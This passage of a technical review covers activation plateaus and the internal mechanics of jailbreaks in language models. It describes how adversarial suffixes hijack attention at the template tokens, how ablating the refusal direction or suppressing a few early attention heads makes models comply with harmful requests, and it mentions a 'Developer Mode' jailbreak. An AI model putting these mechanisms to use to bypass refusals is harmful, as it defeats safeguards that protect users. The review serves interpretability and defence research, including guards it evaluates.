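In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the jump to the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large. The plateaus disappeared when they froze the outputs of these blocks at their average values, but freezing the attention outputs made little difference. Each successive layer flattened the plateaus further and sharpened the boundary between them. The feed-forward Jacobians were also largest at the boundary, so the same block amplifies perturbations much more there than on the plateau.

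The mutual correction that Patrawala and colleagues found cannot be the whole explanation for plateaus, because GPT-2 has plateaus but showed no such correction.

### Proportional change inside a plateau

The two sets of results are compatible because a plateau is not perfectly flat. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the gently sloping linear part at the start of the response curve. The researchers increased a nudge in steps of 0.5 in GPT-2 small, where activations have a typical length of 56. The output changed fastest when the nudge reached an average length of 20.6 towards another real activation, or 26.2 towards a random point with the same mean and covariance.

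Suppose a model's final activations move by 0.2 per unit of nudge length up to 20, and by 10 per unit from 20 to 22. Nudges of 0.001 and 0.002 then move them by 0.0002 and 0.0004, in exact proportion. A nudge of 20 moves them by 4, and one of 22 moves them by 24. An experiment with only tiny nudges would give an exponent of 1 and show no sign of the boundary at 20.

The exponent also doesn't indicate the slope, since responses of 0.2 per unit and 100 per unit are both proportional. A nudge can therefore grow in the early layers and still affect the output much less than it would near a boundary.

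Jaca and colleagues probably used nudges far too small to cross a plateau. A length of 20.6 is about 50,000 times 0.0004, though the comparison is rough because the models' activations differ in scale. None of these studies tested this explanation directly by increasing a nudge in a single model from the size of rounding error until it reached a plateau's edge.

The choice of measure adds to the apparent flatness. Heimersheim and Mendel used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change in the scores, so a tenth of the change gives a hundredth of the divergence. The curve would therefore look flat at first even if the scores changed in proportion to the nudge. This cannot explain the whole result, since random starting vectors gave no plateau with the same measure, and Giglemiani and colleagues found plateaus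 using ordinary distance.

A tiny nudge can also change the chosen token without leaving a plateau if two tokens are nearly tied, and a nudge that crosses a boundary can leave the token unchanged if the same token scores highest on both sides. Recording only the text can therefore miss a large internal change, and recording only distances can miss a small change that alters the answer.

### Rewritten questions

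Rewriting a prompt is a more realistic change than adding a tiny nudge, and a linear approximation can fail badly for rewrites. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on 500 multiple-choice questions and six rewrites of each, intended to preserve the task. The model answered 399 of the original questions correctly but got 8% of the rewrites of those questions wrong.

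The researchers used the gradient at a middle layer to predict which rewrites would cause an error, with an AUROC of 0.683. Using the correct answer's lead on the original question instead gave 0.869. Combining that lead with the perturbation's size and its gain over a few late layers gave 0.953, and 0.910 in Gemma 4 31B. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the late layers using the same questions.

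Size and gain help predict errors, but direction also matters. In a test on 250 new logic questions, Hu and colleagues edited the attention output at layer 54 of 64 in Qwen3-32B. Moving the last token's output toward its value for the original question repaired 13 of 27 errors. Equally large changes in random directions repaired none in 108 attempts. An earlier version of the edit had shown no clear benefit across all questions, so this result supports only the revised version.

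The useful direction also depended on context. When the researchers rearranged the answer options in four orders, 32 rewrites caused an error in at least one order, but 28 of those caused an error in only one order and none in all four. A guard that always removed the same direction would be poorly suited to errors like these. The repair also used the original question's activations, which a guard would not have for an unfamiliar prompt.

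### Which directions the layers correct

Many researchers think models represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, an arrangement called *superposition*. If so, the concepts' directions cannot all be perpendicular, and each active concept slightly activates others. To compute reliably, later layers would have to correct these errors by suppressing the interference while still responding to concepts that are actually present. Nudges along concept directions should therefore have more effect than nudges in other directions.

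Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 responded sooner to nudges towards other real activations than to random nudges. Heimersheim later lost confidence in this result. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better random baseline, and the choice of baseline may explain much of the original difference.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) designed a stricter test in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated activations at layer 2 and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. The *plateau-breaking angle* is the smallest rotation at which this change exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest change that both directions could produce on their own.

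To get a concept direction, they took the average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then compared two such directions with mixtures of them. If the directions alone break the plateau at angles $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the angle $\alpha$ for a mixture follows

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p=1,$$

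where $\varphi$ sets the proportions of the mixture. If $p$ is 2, the model does not favour the two directions over their mixtures. If $p$ is above 2, a mixture needs a larger rotation, as the theory predicts for concept directions.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Average $p$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Search for the largest effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
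| Random differences between activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Highest variance | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations into a small number of active features. The result for matched prompts also held in five other models, with different layers and with other measures of the response. $p$ fell steadily to 2 as the researchers rotated the concept directions towards random ones.

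Concept directions break the plateau at only slightly smaller angles than mixtures do. If each of two directions breaks it at 30°, an equal mixture also breaks it at 30° when $p$ is 2, but at 31.5° when $p$ is 2.3, the median for matched prompts. If the thresholds were completely independent, the mixture would break it at 45°. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that imperfect concept directions make the effect look weaker than it is. In a toy network whose true directions they knew, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they used moderately wrong directions.

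The choice of direction matters much more than whether that direction is a mixture. Output probabilities were up to about 70 times as sensitive to some directions as to others.

The results do not prove that superposition causes plateaus, because the layers might push unusual activations back towards the range produced by normal text without treating individual concepts separately. A high $p$ also does not show that a direction represents a concept, since some directions found in preliminary searches for the highest $p$ did not otherwise behave like concepts.

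### Basins for refusal and compliance

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied the shape of basins in the activation spaces of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They moved an activation around a circle, keeping its length fixed, passed each point through several layers, and measured how fast the output moved as the angle changed. A *basin* is a region where the output moves slowly compared with the surroundings, though the layers need not shrink every perturbation inside it.

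A barrier where the result changed quickly usually separated two real activations. Synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones tended to share a single basin. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.984. As synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth in length became more like that of real activations, which suggests that the layers gradually correct them.

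This does not yet provide a way to detect jailbreaks. A jailbreak is text, so the model computes its activations in the usual way, even if the text is gibberish. Finlayson and colleagues compared activations from ordinary documents with artificial vectors and did not test adversarial suffixes.

The researchers examined refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Along a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, many answer tokens had two basins, one for tokens from a compliant answer and one for tokens from a refusal. When the researchers moved only the first answer token into the refusal basin, the model refused to explain why the sky is blue, and the later tokens fell into the refusal basin without further edits. This is a demonstration on example prompts rather than a measured success rate.

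If steering works by moving activations between basins, a correction must be strong enough to cross the boundary without overshooting the neighbouring basin. An experiment that steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese tested this by comparing one tuned strength for all tokens with a strength chosen for each token to land in that basin.

On web text, choosing the strength separately raised the share of Chinese outputs from 74.8% to 77.9% and cut the share of clearly non-Chinese outputs from 8.2% to 6.6%. The gains were smaller on Wikipedia, which was also used to tune the fixed strength. A guard that edits activations may face the same problem, since later layers could absorb a correction that is too weak.

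### From random nudges to attacks

To cross a linear classifier's decision boundary in $d$ dimensions, a random nudge has to be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the shortest nudge that would cross it. Only the component pointing straight at the boundary matters, and that component is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ of a random nudge's length. With 4,096 dimensions, the factor is 64. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with 2,500 dimensions in which the random nudge has to be at least 15 times as long.

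Even partial control over the direction helps an attacker. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an attacker who can choose the best direction within a random $m$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space. This attacker needs a nudge about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the best possible one. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, the factor is 10. In a 4,096-dimensional space, that nudge could still be about a sixth as long as a random one.

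These ratios do not apply directly to language models, because their boundaries are curved and their inputs are tokens. In GPT-2 small, nudges towards random points had to be only about 1.3 times as long as nudges towards real activations. But an attacker could find worse targets than real activations, so this ratio is weak evidence about an optimised attack.

Random tests are therefore more informative when a model fails them. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that safety training can break down under random noise in the activations or weights, or when developers store the weights at lower precision. Such a failure shows that the model is fragile even without an attacker. If a model passes, a small nudge in a direction that random sampling almost never finds may still switch it from refusing to complying.

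None of the nudge experiments tested an optimised jailbreak. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim came closest by searching for the directions with the largest effect on later activations, but they did not search for directions that produce harmful answers. The plateau experiments also changed the last token's vector directly, whereas an adversarial suffix acts on it through attention. Attention played a small role in GPT-2's plateaus, but it may therefore play a larger one for a suffix.

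## How an adversarial suffix reaches the last token

An adversarial suffix comes after the harmful request and before the *template tokens*, fixed markers that end the user's turn and start the model's. The model predicts the first token of its answer at the last of these markers. That marker is the same with or without a suffix, so it starts with the same embedding, and the perturbation there is zero before the first layer. The suffix can affect this position only through attention. Researchers have traced how it does so by blocking attention and copying activations in running models.

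### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, provided a way to measure a suffix's effect at the last token. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones at every layer and template position, then kept the difference vector that worked best on separate prompts.

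Adding this vector at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga. The researchers also removed the vector's direction from every activation $x$,

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^\top x,$$

where $\hat r$ is the vector scaled to length 1. The models then largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

Arditi and colleagues ran Qwen 1.8B Chat on 128 harmful instructions in three versions: alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token, the activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction for the plain instructions and those with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment fell to about the level of harmless instructions. The eight attention heads that normally contribute most to this direction contributed much less, and their attention shifted from the request to the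 suffix.

This result comes from one suffix on one small model, and treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along them had much the same effect. *Minionese* (2026) describes evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing.

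### Blocking the path from the suffix

The most detailed tracing comes from Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They combined 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma-2-2B with 741 harmful instructions to make nearly 900,000 prompts, then sampled 1,000 successful jailbreaks from these. In each test, they blocked one group of later tokens from attending to the suffix at every layer.

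Nearly every attack failed when the template tokens could not attend to the suffix. Blocking the opening words of the answer from attending to the suffix stopped attacks only occasionally.

The first result follows partly from the architecture. The suffix leaves the request's vectors unchanged. If the template tokens are also unable to attend to the suffix, their activations are almost the same as for the plain request, differing only because the tokens are further from the request. The model should therefore predict the same first token as for the plain request, which is usually the start of a refusal.

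In a second, more informative version of the test, Ben-Tov and colleagues started the answer with a phrase of agreement, so the model no longer chose the opening. The answer's tokens could still attend to the suffix directly. For most suffixes, blocking the template tokens still stopped more than 60% of the attacks. The template tokens therefore carry information that affects the answer well after its first word.

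The researchers also tried the reverse, using 300 pairs of failed and successful attack prompts, with the same instruction in both prompts of a pair. They ran the failed prompt but replaced the attention outputs at its template tokens with those from the successful prompt, which made the model comply in most cases. Also replacing the outputs at the first few answer tokens made it comply slightly more often.

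The experiment shows that the template positions can carry most of the attack. It does not show that all of the attack comes directly from the suffix, because the copied outputs mix contributions from the suffix, the request and the template. Both experiments also changed every layer at once, so they show which positions are involved but not which layers.

### Which tokens dominate the last position

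For evidence about layers, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured where the last template token's attention output comes from. This output is a sum of contributions from the tokens it attends to. If $Y$ is the sum at some layer and $Y_T$ is the part that comes from a group of tokens $T$, the group's *dominance score* is

$$D_T = \frac{\langle Y_T, Y\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}.$$

The scores of all tokens add up to 1, but one group can score above 1 if the other tokens' contributions point partly against the sum. For example, if the suffix contributes (5, 1) and everything else contributes (−1, −1), the sum is (4, 0). The suffix then scores 1.25 and the rest −0.25.

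In one example, the request's contribution to the last token's attention output began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated that output from about layer 15 of 26. The researchers call this *hijacking*. They averaged the scores over the upper half of the layers for 30 harmful instructions. The GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other endings of similar length, including random words, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks.

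Hijacking also helps explain why some suffixes work on many instructions. The researchers optimised each suffix for a single instruction, yet most worked on more than 2% of the instructions and the strongest on 20 to 60%. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between a suffix's success rate and its dominance score at layer 20 was 0.55. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 0.62 at layer 21. In Gemma, dominance in the first and last layers did not predict success.

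The relationship held even among prompts that the model refused, so a high dominance score is not simply a by-product of compliance. This also means a suffix can dominate the last token without making the model comply.

### Weakening the strongest contributions

If hijacking causes the jailbreak, weakening it should restore refusals. Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked all contributions from the user's tokens to the template tokens by attention weight and reduced the top 1% to a tenth of their size. The method does not require identifying suffix tokens, so it can run on every prompt.

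| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 60% → 9% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% → 16% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 24% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model on 805 harmless prompts, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Scores on both drop slightly. Neither benchmark focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where over-refusal is most likely.

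The 60% starting rate reflects the researchers' choice of prompts rather than the attack's usual strength. They also made the suffixes without this guard in place, so the results do not show how well the guard would work against an adaptive attack.

### Attention slipping away from the request

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention the harmful request loses in this shift. For each attention head, they divided the last token's attention to the request during an attack by its attention to the same request without the added text. In Gemma-2-9B, the median ratio was about 0.8 at the start of the suffix search and about 0.3 at the end. Any extra text takes some attention, which may explain the initial 0.8, but the further drop came with optimisation. Three other models of 7 to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

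The pattern also appeared in jailbreaks that use elaborate instructions or many example conversations. When the researchers replaced more of the jailbreak text with the letter "x", attention returned to the request and the attacks succeeded less often.

They then tested a guard called *attention sharpening*, which divides the attention scores for the prompt by a number below 1. This concentrates attention on the tokens that already have the highest scores. On jailbreaks that all worked on the unguarded models, the attack success rate fell to 28% in Gemma-2-9B, 47% in Llama 3.1 8B, 53% in Qwen2.5-7B and 75% in Mistral 7B, so about half of the attacks still succeeded overall. The average AlpacaEval score fell from 83.2% to 80.7%, and the guard added no significant computation.

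This success is weak evidence that sharpening stops attacks by restoring attention to the request. Hu, Chen and Ho point out that sharpening may instead concentrate attention on the jailbreak text. The attack could then fail because the model attends too little to the harmful request to answer it.

Other results show that the total amount of attention is a crude measure. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) found that text wrapped around a harmful request drew attention whether or not the model complied, though switching off carefully chosen heads did reduce compliance. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) found that when adversarial text comes before the request, a jailbreak can succeed even though attention stays mainly on the request at most layers.

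### A push against refusal and a sideways shift

Attention weights show where information comes from but not what it does at the last token. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) splits the suffix's perturbation of the last token's activation into two parts. The *push* is how far the suffix moves the activation against the refusal direction, and the *orthogonal shift* is how far it moves the activation perpendicular to that direction. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a suffix moves the activation from (5, 1) to (2, 5). The push is 3, the orthogonal shift is 4, and the whole perturbation has length 5.

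The researchers measured both parts for 100 harmful requests in four models, using 10,000 suffixes for each of the two smaller models and 100 for each of the larger ones. They used logistic regression to predict whether a given suffix would work on a given request. The "together" columns come from a regression that also included how strongly the plain request pointed along the refusal direction, and interactions between the measures.

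| Model | Push alone | Sideways alone | Push, together | Sideways, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.21 | 0.97 | 2.46 | 0.17 |
| Vicuna-13B | −0.05 | 0.29 | 1.12 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.53 | 2.00 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.46 |

A positive coefficient means that more movement is associated with a higher chance of success. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the coefficient for push alone is 0.93, so the odds of success are 2.5 times as high when the push is one standard deviation larger. In the combined analysis, push had the larger coefficient in every model, but the sideways shift still added information.

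These are correlations at a single layer, and the combined analysis leaves most of the variation in success unexplained. The sideways shift probably mixes several effects. *From Stories to Features* (2026) found that, at the last template token, suffixes also changed features associated with harmful content, reward-model gaming and the disclosure of secrets. A guard that restored only the refusal component would leave all sideways movement in place. In the example above, it would shorten the perturbation only from 5 to 4.

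### From the prompt to the template tokens

Kumar and Ahuja (2026) provide causal evidence about depth in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. Their method, LOCA, searches for a few activation changes that make a successful jailbreak fail. Each change sets one sparse autoencoder feature, at one token and one layer, to its value for the plain request.

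LOCA estimates the effect of each possible change by multiplying how far the feature would move by how strongly the model's next-token prediction responds to that feature. It makes the most promising change, recalculates the estimates and repeats. In Llama 3.1 8B, six to eight changes in an early layer were enough on average to restore the first token of the refusal. Earlier methods often failed even after 20 changes.

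The most useful tokens to change depended on the layer. At layer 3, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's message, which includes the jailbreak text. At layer 7, its changes weren't strongly concentrated in either the message or the template. At layer 15, it tended to change template tokens, although punctuation in the message still mattered. This suggests that much of the information affecting refusal moves to the template tokens between the early and middle layers.

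The dataset covered 35 jailbreak methods, so the result is not specific to suffixes. The main tests checked only the first token of the answer. The repairs used activations from the plain request, which a guard would not normally have.

The features are also hard to interpret. For one jailbreak that told the model it was in "Developer Mode", two changes at layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a feature for harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature for harmless coding questions. At layer 3, restoring refusal for the same jailbreak took five changes. Kumar and Ahuja could not explain why the last one strengthened a feature for harmless questions.

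In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) found that part of the effect begins even earlier. They traced the refusal direction to individual attention heads in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B, using several kinds of jailbreak. In each model, attacks suppressed about 20 heads that normally respond to harmful requests, and more than 60% of these were in layers 0 to 3. Another 17 to 19 heads, mostly in layers 5 to 12, responded more strongly under attack.

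Both groups of heads responded similarly to the request itself, but the added jailbreak text lowered the typical response of the suppressed heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised that of the others by about as much. Imitating the suppression in eight heads on plain harmful requests raised compliance from about zero to 95% in Llama-3 and 82% in Llama-2. The same change in about 20 random heads produced compliance of only 4% and 10%.

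A small number of early heads can therefore switch the model from refusal to compliance, although real attacks may also use other routes. The heads that stay active show that an attack can remove most of the refusal signal at the last token without erasing every sign that the prompt is harmful. A probe could use these heads to detect harmful prompts.

### Growth or transport

A perturbation at the last token can become larger because layers amplify what is already there, or because attention brings in more from other positions. To separate the two, compare an adversarial suffix with a random suffix of the same length, so that every position has a counterpart. For small changes, the perturbation at position $i$ follows

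$$\delta_{l+1}^{(i)} \approx J_l^{ii}\,\delta_l^{(i)} + \sum_{j<i} J_l^{ij}\,\delta_l^{(j)},$$

where $J_l^{ij}$ is the part of the layer's Jacobian that describes how position $j$ affects position $i$. The first term is *growth* if it makes the existing perturbation longer. The second is *transport* from earlier positions. Swapping one suffix for another is a large change, so the equation only illustrates the distinction.

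The two processes can produce a perturbation of the same final size. Suppose each of 32 layers brings a perturbation of 0.1 to the last token, always in the same direction, and no layer amplifies what is already there. The total is 0.1 after the first layer and 3.2 after the last. If only the first layer brings 0.1, and this grows by just under 12% at each later layer, the total also ends at 3.2. Measuring the last token only after the first and last layers would show 32-fold growth in both cases.

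There is strong evidence that attention carries the suffix's effect to the last token. The perturbation at the last token starts at zero, blocking attention from the template tokens to the suffix stops most attacks, and copying the attention outputs at the template tokens restores most of those attacks. The dominance scores suggest that the suffix contributes at many layers rather than all at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) found, in 30 prompt pairs on Llama-2-7B, that jailbreak success correlated with how much the computation shifted to different paths.

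The evidence for growth is much weaker. A dominance score is a share of one layer's attention output, so it can rise even if the perturbation does not get longer. The attention ratio measures where the last token attends, and Ball and colleagues measured the push at only one layer. None of these studies tested growth directly, which would mean letting the suffix affect the last token at one layer, blocking its attention path in later layers, and following the perturbation through them.

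Attention can still amplify a change while moving it between tokens. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the request and 20% to the suffix, raising the suffix's scores by about 2.8 reverses the split. The weights respond most strongly when the request and suffix receive nearly equal attention, as in the attention bounds of Yudin and colleagues. But this amplification occurs where the head divides its attention between tokens, and the perturbation need not keep growing at the last position for it to happen.

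In the growth example, a guard that edits only the last token can remove the perturbation completely by erasing it once after layer 8. In the transport example, the same edit leaves 75% of the final perturbation, because the suffix keeps adding to the last token's perturbation over the next 24 layers.

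## Jailbreak prompts read layer by layer

Researchers have also looked for the layer where jailbreaks in general, not only suffixes, show up in a model's activations. Their answers range from the first layer to the last. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists papers from 2024 that singled out the low, middle or deep layers. Later studies disagree just as widely, mostly because they measure different things.

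### Prompts that separate within six layers

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained small classifiers to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the last token's activations at each layer. They tested models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The harmful requests came from three public collections, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. Accuracy was nearly 80% after the first layer and more than 95% a few layers later. Base models, which have had no safety training, gave about the same results. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn this distinction in pretraining.

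The classifiers could also tell both groups apart from jailbreaks made with GCG and with two methods that write readable prompts, AutoDAN and DeepInception. Before the first layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a linear classifier did no better than guessing (31% accuracy, against 33% for chance), because the chat format ends every prompt with the same token. Its accuracy rose to 85% after the first layer and 99% after the sixth, by which point accuracy was at least 97% in every model.

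Zhou and colleagues nevertheless think that jailbreaks take effect in later layers. They used a technique called the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output step to activations in the middle of the network, to see which words each layer favoured. Around layers 16 to 24 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, these words had a positive tone for harmless requests and a negative tone for harmful ones. Jailbreaks disturbed this pattern. In Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model, the words favoured under jailbreaks included "Sure".

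To test this, the researchers ran plain harmful requests and replaced the last token's vector at layer 23 with one from a harmless request. They did this only while the model generated its first token. The attack success rate rose from 11% to 79% in Vicuna-7B and from 0.2% to 24% in Llama-3-8B, but only from 0% to 2% in Llama-2-7B.

The last token's state at layer 23 can therefore determine how an answer begins. This does not show that jailbreaks act at layer 23, because the model computes the answer's first token from that state a few layers later. Replacing the state at layer 23 should have much the same effect whichever layer a real attack first acted on.

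### Leaving the harmful region or entering it

Gao and colleagues argue that jailbreaks begin to diverge from plain harmful requests in earlier layers. They ran 32,507 prompts through the 32 layers of Vicuna-7B. The prompts were everyday instructions, plain harmful requests and jailbreaks from seven attack methods. They reduced the last token's activations to two dimensions with a method that tries to preserve the distances between points. The jailbreaks lay outside the cluster of plain harmful requests from the low layers onwards, and the shift looked largest in the low and middle layers. In a separate count, fewer than 40% of the jailbreak activations fell inside the region of the plain harmful requests.

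The paper attributes earlier disagreements to small samples. With 100 prompts of each type, most jailbreaks at the first layer fell on the harmless side of a straight boundary. When the researchers used 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, half of the jailbreaks fell on the harmful side. This is a good reason to distrust plots of 100 prompts, but larger samples cannot reconcile studies that measure different things.

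*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* reports that jailbreaks look more like harmful requests as they pass through the layers, whereas Gao and colleagues found that jailbreaks leave the harmful region. The paper plots activations from layers 5, 10 and 15 of Llama-2-7B-Chat in two dimensions, with 150 prompts of each type. The jailbreaks lie between the harmless and harmful requests at layer 5 and have moved in among the harmful ones by layer 15.

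The plot is weak evidence because it covers only three layers, all in the first half of the network. The group of jailbreaks may also be mixed, since the paper labels them as successful but describes some as failed attempts. The researchers ran one causal test, on the four attacks out of 30 that had succeeded in their main experiment. For each attack, they switched off the three features it had activated most strongly, but the model still did not refuse any of the four.

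### Signals that peak in the second half

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's uncertainty changes from one prompt token to the next. They applied the logit lens at eight layers each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B, and computed the entropy of the next-token prediction at every position. Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely. They then measured how steadily the entropy fell or rose over the prompt.

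This entropy trend separated harmful from harmless prompts best between about 50 and 85% of the way through the network. At 69% depth, the share of steps on which entropy moved in the expected direction gave an average AUROC of 0.94 in Llama and Qwen and 0.76 in Gemma.

The decline after this peak is less general than the paper suggests. AUROC for the rank correlation between entropy and position fell from 0.80 to 0.46 at the last layer in Gemma, but only from 0.80 to 0.72 in Llama and from 0.75 to 0.74 in Qwen. The paper's "jailbreaks" were plain harmful requests from three benchmarks, with no attack added. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions without the safety training that a jailbreak has to overcome.

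In a forum post, Hoffend (2025) followed real jailbreak wording through the 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each of the 300 test cases had a base prompt $b$, a changed version $v$ and a paraphrase $p$. The signal at layer $l$ was

$$s_l = d(b_l, v_l) - d(b_l, p_l),$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance, or one minus the cosine similarity. Subtracting the second distance is meant to remove the effect of ordinary rewording. In 240 cases, the changed version was a plain harmful request. The signal grew until about layer 75 and then lost 6 to 13% by the output. In the other 60, the changed version was a jailbreak, and the signal peaked at layer 66 and then lost 51%.

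Hoffend suggests that the model may recognise the attack and then override that recognition in its last layers, but also lists other explanations, such as the unusual format of jailbreak prompts. The sample jailbreak in the post makes the override explanation doubtful. Its base prompt is a request for instructions on breaking into a car, and the changed version adds a false system message before the same request. Because the request is equally harmful in both versions, the signal measures the effect of the added message. If the model refused both, that alone could make their late activations more alike.

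The paraphrase in this example asks how to get into a car without keys, which sounds more innocent than the base prompt. If late layers respond to that difference, the subtracted distance grows and the signal falls, even if the jailbreak's own distance stays the same.

### Successful and failed attempts

In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared jailbreak prompts that worked with ones that failed. For each of 13 attack methods, they averaged the activations of each group and computed the cosine distance between the two averages at each layer. This distance, which they call the *depth of disruption*, fluctuated in the early layers for most attacks and rose sharply at the very end.

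Comparing successful and failed prompts from the same attack avoids much of what makes the other studies hard to interpret. But the two groups will almost inevitably differ in the late layers, even if the attack took effect entirely in the first few, because the activations just before the output determine whether the answer starts with a refusal. The groups may also differ in topic, since some harmful requests are more likely to succeed than others.

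### Safety layers

Some researchers have looked for *safety layers*, meaning layers that refusal depends on more than others. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues that identified such layers by pruning a model layer by layer. Zong and colleagues instead copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, and counted how many refusals the copied weights produced.

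The experiment used two pairs of models, one based on Qwen with 28 layers and one based on Llama 3.1 8B with 32 layers. The test requests were harmful ones that the safety-trained model in a pair refused and the other model answered. In the Qwen pair, copying all the safety-trained model's feed-forward weights into the other model restored refusal on 61 of 100 such requests, while copying all its attention weights restored refusal on 8. Copying the feed-forward weights also transferred mistaken refusals on 33 of 100 harmless requests selected in a similar way.

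The researchers then copied the feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, adding the most useful remaining block at each step. They ran this search six times, once for each pair on each of three benchmarks, and layers 8 to 11 were always the first block added. They describe this as a mid-network concentration, though these layers lie between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the models.

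The effect is only mildly concentrated in particular layers. On the 100 requests, layers 8 to 11 restored 13 refusals on their own, compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23 and 8 for layers 4 to 7. In the Llama pair, no single block restored more than 2 refusals out of 30. On one benchmark, no block restored any, so a tie-break determined which ranked first.

When Zong and colleagues transplanted larger parts of the models, copying both attention and feed-forward weights, the half that restored more refusals differed between the two pairs. The second half of the Qwen model restored 44 refusals and the first half 24. In the Llama pair, on a set of 30 requests, the first half restored 18 and the second half none. Blocks also interact, since six of the seven blocks in the Qwen model restored 64 refusals, but adding the last one reduced the number to 61.

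These results support the weak version of the safety-layer idea, that some layers contribute more to refusal than others, but not the stronger claim that a small set of layers produces refusal on its own. The researchers also tested only plain harmful requests. A jailbreak could defeat refusal without acting in the layers that store most of it, for instance by changing their input.

### Seven studies side by side

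| Study | Model | Measure | Prompts compared | Depth found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Five families, 7B to 70B | Accuracy of small classifiers | Jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, AI-written harmless requests | At least 97% accuracy by the sixth layer |
| Gao and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | Distance in two-dimensional plots | Jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, everyday instructions | Largest shift in low and middle layers |
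| *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Position in two-dimensional plots | Jailbreaks, harmful and harmless requests | Between the groups at layer 5, among harmful requests by layer 15 |
| Nikolenko and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-7B | Trend in entropy along the prompt | Plain harmful requests, ordinary chat prompts | Strongest at about 50–85% of depth |
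| Hoffend | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Cosine distance, minus that of a paraphrase | In the sample case, one request with and without jailbreak text | Peak at layer 66 of 80, then a 51% drop |
| Xu and colleagues | An open-weight model | Cosine distance between averages | Successful and failed attempts by the same attack | Mostly the last layers |
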